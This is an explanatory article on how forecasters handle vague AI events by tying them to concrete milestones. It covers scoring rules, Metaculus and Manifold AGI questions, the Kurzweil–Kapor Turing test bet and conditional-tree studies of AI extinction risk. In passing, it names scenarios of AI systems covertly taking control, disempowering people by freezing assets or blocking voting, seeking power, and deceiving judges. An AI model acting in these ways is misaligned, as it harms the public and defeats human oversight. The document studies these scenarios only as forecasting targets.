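# Forecasting hard-to-define AI events by linking them to observable milestones

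## Why some AI events are hard to forecast, and what linking questions means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Many people want to know when it will arrive, or how likely humans are to lose control of AI systems. Neither event has an agreed definition, so a forecasting website cannot simply ask about them and score the answers later. Forecasters therefore link such a *target event* to *milestones*, observable events they expect before or alongside it, and forecast those as well.

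### From question to score

A typical question asks whether an event will happen by a certain date. Written rules, called *resolution criteria*, define what counts as a yes. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people enter probabilities, compares these criteria to a legal contract, in that two careful readers should agree on what they are predicting. If background text on the question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria apply.

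Platforms combine forecasts in different ways. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. An FAQ on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains why the price of a share can serve as a probability. A trader who thinks an event is 90% likely expects a profit from buying at 30 cents, and has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 90 cents. This requires traders with enough money and enough trust in the market to push the price that far. Mispricings persist when fees, better returns elsewhere or fear of a wrong settlement deter traders.

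The next step is settling the question, or *resolution*. On Metaculus, only the platform's administrators can resolve a question. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled is for cases where the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Questions resolved as Ambiguous or Annulled don't produce a score.

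The usual score is the Brier score, which weather forecasters used first. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written for a public forecasting site that grew out of a research project on crowd prediction, defines it as squared error: for each possible answer, take the gap between the forecast and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), square it, and add up the results. Someone who said 70% for an event that then happened scores

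(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.98. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Some sites count only the "yes" answer, which halves every figure.)

The Brier score squares the error because simpler rules can reward dishonesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they put on the correct answer. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by answering honestly, but 0.70 by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same forecaster expects 0.42 by answering honestly and 0.60 by claiming certainty. A scoring rule is called *proper* if the honest answer always has the best expected score.

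A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, because a 70% forecast allows for the event not happening. Over many questions, an observer can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the events a forecaster gave 70% should have happened. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The Brier score also rewards making that distinction. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community's forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether the score counts the error on one outcome or on both yes and no.

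AGI has no perfect definition. Even with one, AGI would arrive at most once, and one outcome isn't enough to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

### Precision against meaning

Some AI events make good forecasting questions. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the example of chess, which had an accepted rating scale. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other early forecasts were about "machine intelligence" in general, which had no such scale. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this is partly why those forecasts did badly.

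AGI has the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call it a family of related concepts. (Language models drafted most of the text of their study, which RAND published, and the human researchers revised and checked it.) These concepts include AI that can do most economically valuable work at a human level, AI that can automate nearly all of AI research, and AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, often called transformative AI. Forecasters also differ over whether they mean the point when a capable system first exists (perhaps only inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, or when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Wording matters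 a great deal in practice. In a single survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 under one wording and 2116 under another.

A question writer can respond by being very exact. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Metaculus question that counts an AI system as general only if it meets four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to unmask the machine, with text, images and audio allowed.
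- It puts together a 1:8 scale model of a particular Ferrari, or an equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic parts.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

One integrated system must do all of this, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

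People can forecast this question, and most will agree on what it asks, but it may not track AGI. The answer would stay at No if an AI system could do every desk job in the economy but could not handle small plastic parts. A system might also meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold down a job for a month. Sarma and colleagues argue that written criteria describe a narrower achievement, which is easier to reach, so platform forecasts of AGI probably come out too early compared with surveys. That seems right for the exam questions but doubtful for the model car. The direction of the error depends on which condition turns out to be hardest, and nobody knows that when the question opens.

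A precise rule can give the wrong date even for a simple event, and a rule for AGI could be wrong by years. *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter article from the venture investor a16z crypto, describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end. The rule relied on the federal personnel office's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office didn't update its page until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money.

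The alternative is to write the question loosely and let someone judge the outcome. GJ Open does this for some important events, asking the question in plain language and reserving the final decision for itself. Its FAQ describes a tension between making a question specific and keeping it relevant, because many paths can lead to the same big event and a rule that lists only one or two may miss it.

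Loosely worded questions invite disputes, especially when money is at stake. More than $6 million went into contracts on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, according to a16z crypto. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Who got paid depended on whether the market followed official information or credible reporting. Another market, with over $200 million in bets, asked whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. It first resolved to Yes because several news outlets had called his outfit a suit, then changed to No after holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA challenged the result.

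Traders who see this coming bet on how the judge will rule as well as on whether the event will happen. Suppose they think an event is 40% likely, and put the chance of a yes from the judge at 90% if it happens and 20% if it does not. A share is then worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, or 48 cents. An outsider who reads that price as a 48% chance of the event has misread the traders' estimate, and cannot recover the 40% without knowing how they expect the judge to rule.

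Platforms differ in who decides how a question resolves. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, whoever creates a market usually settles it, and Astral Codex Ten reckons that most traders put the risk of dishonesty below 1% for well-known creators with a good reputation. A harder problem is that an honest judge can still have an odd idea of what "human-level" means, which traders must also take into account. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to leave resolution to the platform's own staff, and to avoid questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve unless their importance justifies the effort. The Ferrari question does not fit this advice well, because as a last resort it leaves the decision to a committee of its author and two experts the author chooses. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council,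 a person or group with authority to pick the answer that best fits the question.

"AI takes control" is harder still. People might hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time, with no particular day on which control passed. If a system took control covertly, journalists would have nothing to report, and Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the available evidence doesn't settle it. If humans went extinct, no one could collect winnings from a correct bet. Astral Codex Ten concludes that prediction markets are poorly suited to such questions and prefers forecasting tournaments, where a forecaster's record on present-day questions can determine how much weight to give their distant forecasts.

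### Linking the event to something observable

Other fields have met this problem. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a Stanford workshop where the economist Susan Athey gave the example of an education programme whose real purpose is to raise earnings. Researchers cannot wait ten years to see whether it does, so they look for a short-term measure that predicts later earnings well. Athey warned that improving the short-term measure can work directly against the long-term goal.

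Forecasters link hard-to-define AI events to observable ones in one of three ways. They can choose a single stand-in question, such as the Ferrari question, and treat its answer as the answer to the real one. They can build a chain of milestones joined by *conditional forecasts*, each giving the probability of one event if another does or does not happen. Or they can track several indicators together and treat AGI as a hidden quantity that all of them partly reflect. Some people also hope that a milestone will act as a *fire alarm*, making it common knowledge that danger is near and that it is acceptable to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that no milestone will do this.

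All three ways of linking rest on a piece of elementary probability. Let E be the target event, say AGI by the end of 2035, and let M be a milestone, say an AI system that completes a software project of several weeks by itself before the end of 2028. (Sarma and colleagues suggest a milestone of this kind as a trigger for rethinking any plan that assumes AGI is far off.) Either M happens or it does not, so the probability of E is the sum of two parts:

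P(E) = P(E|M) × P(M) + P(E|not M) × P(not M)

The term P(E|M) is the probability of E if M happens, and P(E|not M) the probability of E if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone 60%, thinks AGI 50% likely if it happens, and 5% likely if it does not. Then

P(E) = 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.30 + 0.02 = 32%.

Good news about coding systems now raises P(M) to 90%, so the forecast for E becomes 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 45.5%. The 30-point rise in P(M)
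raises the forecast by only 13.5 points because each point added to P(M) adds 0.45 points to the forecast, which is the difference between the two conditional forecasts (0.50 − 0.05). If that difference were zero, M would carry no information about E, even if M were exciting in itself.

The formula also shows when a forecaster's numbers are inconsistent. Anyone who accepts the first three numbers but still gives AGI a 40% chance must change one of the four.

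Raising the forecast from 32% to 45.5% assumes that the news changed neither conditional forecast, but often it will change at least one. Participants at the Stanford workshop pointed out that a gain on a single metric may come from overfitting, which means tuning a system to the test without improving what the test is meant to measure. If P(M) has risen because developers are now training for that exact milestone, reaching it is weaker evidence than before, and P(E|M) should fall. If P(E|M) falls from 50% to 35%, the new total is 32%, the same as before the news.

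Only P(M) and P(not M), which is 1 minus P(M), will soon have a clear answer among the terms on the right-hand side. By 2029 everyone will know whether the milestone happened, and an observer can check a forecaster's calibration over many such milestones. The two conditional terms remain judgements. Conditional questions on forecasting platforms help only partly. On Metaculus, a *conditional pair* links a "parent" question to a "child" question and asks for the child's probability twice, once if the parent resolves Yes and once if it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't happen, so half of every pair goes unscored. The child must also be an existing yes-or-no question with its own criteria, so "AGI" can't be the child until somebody defines it, and the defined version is only a stand-in. A forecaster who means AGI in the fuller sense has to judge how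 the stand-in relates to it, and no platform will score that judgement.

That matters because people disagree about this link. A second forecaster might share every number in the first example except one, giving AGI only a 20% chance even if the milestone happens. This forecaster's overall AGI forecast is 14%, compared with the first forecaster's 32%. If an AI system completes the project in 2028, the first forecaster moves to 50% and the second to 20%. The gap between them grows from 18 to 30 percentage points, even though they agreed on how likely the milestone was.

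## The view that one well-defined stand-in is enough

Many forecasters pick one precise stand-in for AGI and leave readers to judge how closely it matches AGI. The two best-known questions of this kind, both on Metaculus, are when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear and when the first "general" AI system will appear. The conditions for the second include building the model Ferrari.

A single well-defined stand-in has considerable practical advantages. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened on Metaculus in January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. About 1,700 people had forecast it by the end of October 2025, when their combined estimate was October 17, 2027. Other questions can also build on it. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, which nobody could score without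 a rule for when the count begins. The median answer from 332 forecasters was 32.8 months.

A written definition also makes the forecast easier to correct. A reader who thinks one of the criteria is too easy can name it and add a few years to the date. Readers can't correct a forecast of undefined "AGI" this way, because each forecaster may have had a different system in mind.

### What the criteria are meant to capture

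The weaker question had a bolder title at first, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows. Its author conceded that AGI is hard to define and wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. He also accepted that the bar was arguably lower than in another Metaculus question, about machines matching humans in an adversarial test. Metaculus later changed the title to "weakly general AI". The criteria in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy of the question under its new name, are the same as before. A single system has to do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

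- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. This covers open-ended conversation, where a judge can bring up anything.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "The sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", a reader needs to know something about sofas and doors to see what was too wide. The target here is common sense.
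- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, so the system has to reason about unfamiliar problems and can't rely on having seen the answers.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Rewards in this game are rare, so random button-pressing achieves little. The time limit tests whether a system can learn something new about as quickly as a person.

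The system must also be "unified", meaning that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is much of the argument for the question, because one system with four such unrelated skills would probably have many others that nobody thought to test.

The stronger question keeps the clause and sets harder tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy with the same criteria, describes the tasks as ones that at least some humans can complete. The stronger question's longer Turing test checks whether a system can keep up a convincing conversation when judges deliberately ask difficult questions. The Ferrari task represents physical skill and following written instructions in the real world. The exam questions, from a dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, cover breadth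 of expertise, and the minimum mark in each subject means that a system cannot make up for ignorance of physics with high marks in law. The programming problems represent skilled professional work, and counting only the first answer prevents a developer from generating a hundred programs and submitting the best one. In October 2025 the median date for the stronger question was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

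Even these criteria leave a lot to judgement. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed, and someone has to decide what is "equivalent" to a 1:8 Ferrari. A demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers can also resolve the question without waiting for the author's committee, so a company with commercial reasons to announce general AI could play a large part in settling it.

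### Betting on a single test

An older stand-in is the Turing test alone. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

The exchange between Kurzweil and Kapor contains perhaps the best argument for relying on one test. Kurzweil claimed that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed Turing test without fully human-level intelligence. A judge can move from current events to childhood memories to jokes, and the machine has to keep up while inventing a consistent human life story. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect SAT score or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought those depended on recalling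 facts. He did not expect one to do as well in free conversation, since much of what people know comes from having bodies and feelings and never gets written down. Although the two disagreed deeply about machine intelligence, they named an event that would settle their bet.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out in full, show how much work that took. A committee of three runs the test. Each man, or his representative, has one seat, and a third person with middle-ground views has the other. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer must then pass two tests:

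- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils. A computer ranked 3, 2 and 4 has a median of 3, so it passes if two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

The rules still have gaps. They require at least three trials in each session but give no formula for combining the results. The two men, or the committee if one of them is unavailable, can also change a rule that proves unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent.

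Metaculus' question on the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), had a probability of 85% in September 2025, with 524 forecasters. Its question on tests outside the bet, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), had a median of May 10, 2029 in October 2025, with 175 forecasters.

Manifold went further and used a Turing test as its main measure of AGI. In its market *AGI When?*, about 1,100 people have traded on the year when a system will exist that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The site displays the market's forecast on a large clock on its AI page. The expected year was 2031 in Manifold's April 2025 figures, 2038 in its March 2026 figures, and 2046 by May 9, 2026.

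AI is unlikely to have got 15 years further from holding a human conversation over those 13 months. Part of the shift may come from the arithmetic. The "expected" year is an average weighted by probability, and traders treat the last option, 2049, as "2049 or later". Moving 40 percentage points of probability from 2030 to 2049 raises the average by 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 years. Doubts about the test may also have contributed. In comments on the market, several traders doubt that anyone will hold a suitable test, and one argues that no company will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as passing would require. The criteria, which are still marked as a draft, require only a system that could pass, but that would be hard to show without a test.

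The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and under the rules of Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the foundation counts. This makes the bet easier to settle, but its outcome then depends partly on whether someone enters a machine that will pretend to be human.

### Two ways to miss AGI

A system could meet the Ferrari question's criteria without being AGI, or be AGI and fail them. The weaker Metaculus question may be close to having both problems. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reported that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game: GPT-3 the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 a Turing test comparable to the Loebner Prize. This is a second-hand report of an informal claim, and it names three different models,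 whereas the question requires a single system. But if Mollick is roughly right, the main obstacle left between current AI and "weakly general AI" is a 1980s video game that no business needs a language model to play. The question could stay open for years because developers have other priorities, or resolve soon after a research team takes an interest, and neither date would be much evidence about AGI.

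The Turing test criterion has its own problems. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. The contest last ran in 2019, in a very different format, so a judge now has to imagine what a winning performance would have looked like. The Metaculus question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as Ambiguous.

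Whether AI has already passed the Turing test depends on which version of the test is used. A trader in Manifold's AGI market cited a paper in which participants mistook GPT-4.5, instructed to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. Other traders replied that the conversations lasted five minutes and that the participants were not especially sharp. Under Kurzweil's rules, they would last two hours. A system that could do any intellectual job would still fail every version of the test if it always admitted to being a machine.

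Manifold's small market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is an attempt to measure part of this gap. When Metaculus' stronger question resolves, the market's creator will judge the system responsible. The market resolves to No if he is comfortable calling the system AGI, and to Yes if calling it AGI seems absurd. If he is unsure, he can cancel the market or settle it at a percentage, probably by polling a couple of AI safety researchers. As a rough guide, he will ask whether anything fundamental prevents the system from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war, or whether it just needs more resources. On April 19, 2026, the price of Yes was 76%.

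Taken at face value, this means there is only about a 24% chance that the system will deserve the name. To see what that would do to a forecast, let S be the stronger question resolving by June 2033, which forecasters gave about 50% in October 2025, and let A be the arrival of AGI by the same date. Splitting P(A) by whether S happens, as in the earlier milestone example, gives

P(A) = 0.24 × 0.50 + P(A|not S) × 0.50.

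The first part comes to 12%, ignoring the chance that the system falls short but real AGI follows before the deadline. The second part covers AGI that arrives before any system has assembled the Ferrari, which the market doesn't price. If that has a 10% chance when S doesn't happen, the total is 17%. At 40%, the total is 32%. Even if the market priced "too weak" perfectly, forecasters would still have to guess this half of the correction.

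This price is also far from perfect. Only seven people had traded in the market, with less than 200 units of play money involved, while Manifold gives newcomers 1,000 units to start trading. A trader who thinks 76% is wrong may have to wait decades for a small profit, since the market's listed closing year is 3000. The market can also settle at a percentage, so the price isn't simply the probability of a clear Yes. Traders would also arrive at 76% if they expected a clear Yes with 65% probability, a clear No with 13%, and a settlement averaging 50% in the remaining 22% of cases (0.65 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.76). The market states the problem clearly, but its price is best treated as a few people's guess.

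### Keeping the vague wording

If the problem is that a stand-in replaces AGI, another remedy is to ask about AGI itself and let people judge when it has arrived. At least in principle, this avoids absurd results, since no sensible judge would deny that a system is AGI just because it had never played *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The loosest version states a general idea and leaves the details for later. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* describes AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. It traded at 29% in April 2026, with 249 traders. In November 2025, a moderator added that it would also resolve to No if another market on the year of AGI's arrival did, and that after a Yes "we dig into the nitty gritty". People who had already bought shares learned only then how the market would work. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence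 When We See It?* explains that the details are hard to avoid because people who agree that AGI means matching humans at most tasks can still argue about which tasks and which humans.

Leaving the decision to a loosely described group of judges doesn't help much. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to Metaculus' weaker question but required agreement among "industry experts". One trader treated it as the Metaculus question and bet against it because of the Atari game and unified system requirements. Another refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased.

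A question can instead name one judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk that asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another question in the tournament used criteria similar to those on Metaculus: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, exam questions, programming problems and the Atari game. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of experts and of superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions.

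| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | Median year for the written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| Experts | 45.5% | 85.0% | 2046 |

Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives a 50% chance of Bostrom's verdict by about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. These dates are 17 and 10 years later, respectively, than the same groups' dates for the written criteria. The estimate is crude, and only about 30 superforecasters and between 12 and 24 experts answered. Still, the gap fits the suspicion that forecasters see the written criteria as easier to meet, though some of it may only reflect how long they expected Bostrom to take to decide.

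The contrast was bigger in a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters surveyed gave a median of 13% by 2070, while the straight line for Bostrom's verdict passes through about 42% in that year. The survey had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that superforecasters expected Bostrom to accept something well short of full automation. A question that relies on one person's verdict depends on that person's idea of AGI. That person may also change their mind or stop answering, and few people who were adults in 2022 will be alive to give a verdict in 2100.

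A resolution council spreads this risk, because it can replace members who leave. It also suits questions where the facts exist but nobody has counted them. *Long list of AI questions* includes one on whether at least 15% of US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI. No patent office routinely publishes that figure, so the council's best estimate resolves the question. With AGI, the council would have to estimate something its own members might disagree about. Forecasters would also be predicting the views of people who may not have been appointed yet.

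### Asking a panel to agree

The most developed alternative combines a fairly precise definition with a vote. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does.

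The definition describes a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This fixes several problems with the older criteria, because the system doesn't need to do physical work or pass as human, and a high score on one famous test set isn't enough. But the definition would exclude a system that could do everything at six times the cost of a human, as well as one that its developer kept for internal use. A system that fell short in just one occupation wouldn't count either.

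The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The headline date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that agreement never comes this century. For someone who held exactly the median expert's views, the overall chances would be

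by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%.

This person would reach an even chance only in the late 2050s. (These sums describe an imaginary expert. Multiplying two medians doesn't in general give the median of all the experts' combined answers.)

A majority vote protects the result from one eccentric judge, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction of the panel's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2045. Another panellist may give the same answer because they expect AGI in 2045 and instant agreement. Readers can't tell these two views apart from the published median. Panellists who misread the question and report when they expect AGI make the median even harder to interpret.

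The institute ran into this problem with an earlier LEAP question about how fast AI would progress by 2030. Its report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report and, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement too. The difference matters because a forecaster could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

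The panel may also not last long enough to take the vote. The institute launched LEAP as a three-year survey, while the AGI question runs to 2100. Researchers can score panellists against one another in the meantime, but to check the 2050 forecast against an actual majority, someone must keep the panel going, replace members who leave, and ask them again.

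## The view that a chain of conditional milestones works better

Forecasters who rely on a single proxy for AGI may wait decades for an answer, which may turn out to have little to do with AGI. Supporters of milestone chains want several answers along the way, and want to state beforehand how much each one should change their AGI forecast.

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed something similar in "A Better Crystal Ball", a *Foreign Affairs* article on combining scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners imagine several futures and decide what to do in each, but there are usually too many to prepare for. Forecasters give probabilities for specific events, but become less accurate the further ahead they look. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which imagined future was emerging.

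The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure that grew partly out of this idea. Analysts start with a "strategic issue" too broad to forecast. They list the "drivers" that influence it, split these into narrower sub-drivers where needed, then look for "signals", specific events or metrics that show how a driver is changing. If the issue is AGI, one driver might be how long AI systems can work unsupervised, and a signal might be the several-week software project from the earlier example. Forecasters see only the questions about signals. Analysts then combine the forecasts into a summary, dashboard or index, a step the initiative calls recomposition.

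Recomposition depends on analysts' judgment of how the signals bear on the strategic issue. Two analysts could accept the same forecasts for every signal and still disagree about the issue, with no record of why. Conditional forecasts give each link a probability that others can see and dispute.

### How the conditional trees study worked

The most thorough attempt to do this for AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts describe the events that would change their minds. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with a number on each link showing how much one event raises or lowers the probability of the next. In the paper's made-up example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

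Their tree ended with human extinction caused by AI before 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world population to below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. This event is more clearly defined than AGI, but nobody can learn anything useful by waiting to see whether it happens, so the milestones have to provide evidence while there is still time to use it.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funders and their own networks. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%, and the researchers included the superforecasters to represent people who thought the risk was low. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named a series of increasingly strong warning signs, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an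 earlier sign had occurred. For each one, the interviewee also estimated the probability of extinction if that sign occurred. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions.

A separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, so interviewees didn't have to write proper resolution criteria themselves. The team also adjusted the thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. One question, on "administrative disempowerment", resolves to Yes if AI systems in any country do one of several things by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

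At 20 minutes a question, rating all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. The researchers therefore began with a screening round, in which eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The main survey used thirteen questions. Most had scored well in the screening, but the researchers also included two chosen at random from the bottom half, as a check, and two popular questions from Metaculus.

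The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven experts answered random subsets of three or six questions, so each question received only four to six expert answers. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two more of the study's questions and eight more from Metaculus and Manifold, bringing the totals for comparison to 13 study questions and ten popular platform questions.

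For each milestone, respondents gave its probability, P(c), and the probability of extinction if it happened, P(U|c). Together with their overall probability of extinction, P(U), these answers determine the probability if the milestone does not happen:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(U|c) × P(c)] / [1 − P(c)]

Many respondents initially gave inconsistent probabilities. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can't consistently give a milestone a 10% chance and extinction a 20% chance if that milestone occurs, because those two estimates imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The survey software asked people to revise such answers.

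### What a question is worth

The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their forecast. It depends on both the size of the change and the chance of getting the answer that causes it.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

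It is 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to zero when the event is certain or impossible. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define value of information as the entropy of the present forecast minus the average entropy after the answer arrives:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))

McCaslin and colleagues use a version that measures the distance between the old forecast and the new one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, averaging this distance over the two possible answers gives the same result.

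Suppose someone gives the target event a 10% chance, the milestone a 20% chance, and the target a 30% chance if the milestone happens. The probability without the milestone is then (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.80 = 5%. The three entropies are

H(10%) = 0.469 bits
H(30%) = 0.881 bits
H(5%) = 0.286 bits

and the value of information is

0.469 − 0.20 × 0.881 − 0.80 × 0.286 = 0.064 bits.

A Yes would leave this person less certain, since 30% is closer to 50% than 10% is. The question still has value because a No, which is four times as likely as a Yes, would leave them more certain.

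A value of 0.064 bits is hard to interpret on its own, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the largest possible value, which a question would reach if its answer settled the target event completely. That maximum is the 0.469 bits of uncertainty the forecaster started with, so this question scores 0.064 / 0.469 = 13.6%. This *percentage of maximum* is the share of the uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove. It makes people with very different forecasts easier to compare. The superforecasters' average forecast, a 0.25% chance of extinction, leaves only about 0.025 bits of uncertainty to remove, while the experts' average of 16.8% leaves about 0.65 bits.

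Dramatic events often score badly on this measure. If the milestone in the example had only a 1% chance of happening but would raise the target event from 10% to 90%, it would score about 5.5%, less than half the milder milestone's score. Forecasters probably wouldn't see such an event, and its absence would lower their forecast only to 9.2%.

### What the forecasters rated highly

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters on average rated the study's questions nine times as informative as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the 13 study questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28% of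 the maximum.

The table shows some of the ratings. The relative risk is the probability of extinction if the milestone happens divided by the present probability, averaged over respondents.

| Question | Superforecasters: % of maximum | Superforecasters: relative risk | Experts: % of maximum | Experts: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34 | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |
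| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | 3.55 | 13.4 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power (2050) | 1.59 | 2.4 | 3.00 | 1.4 |
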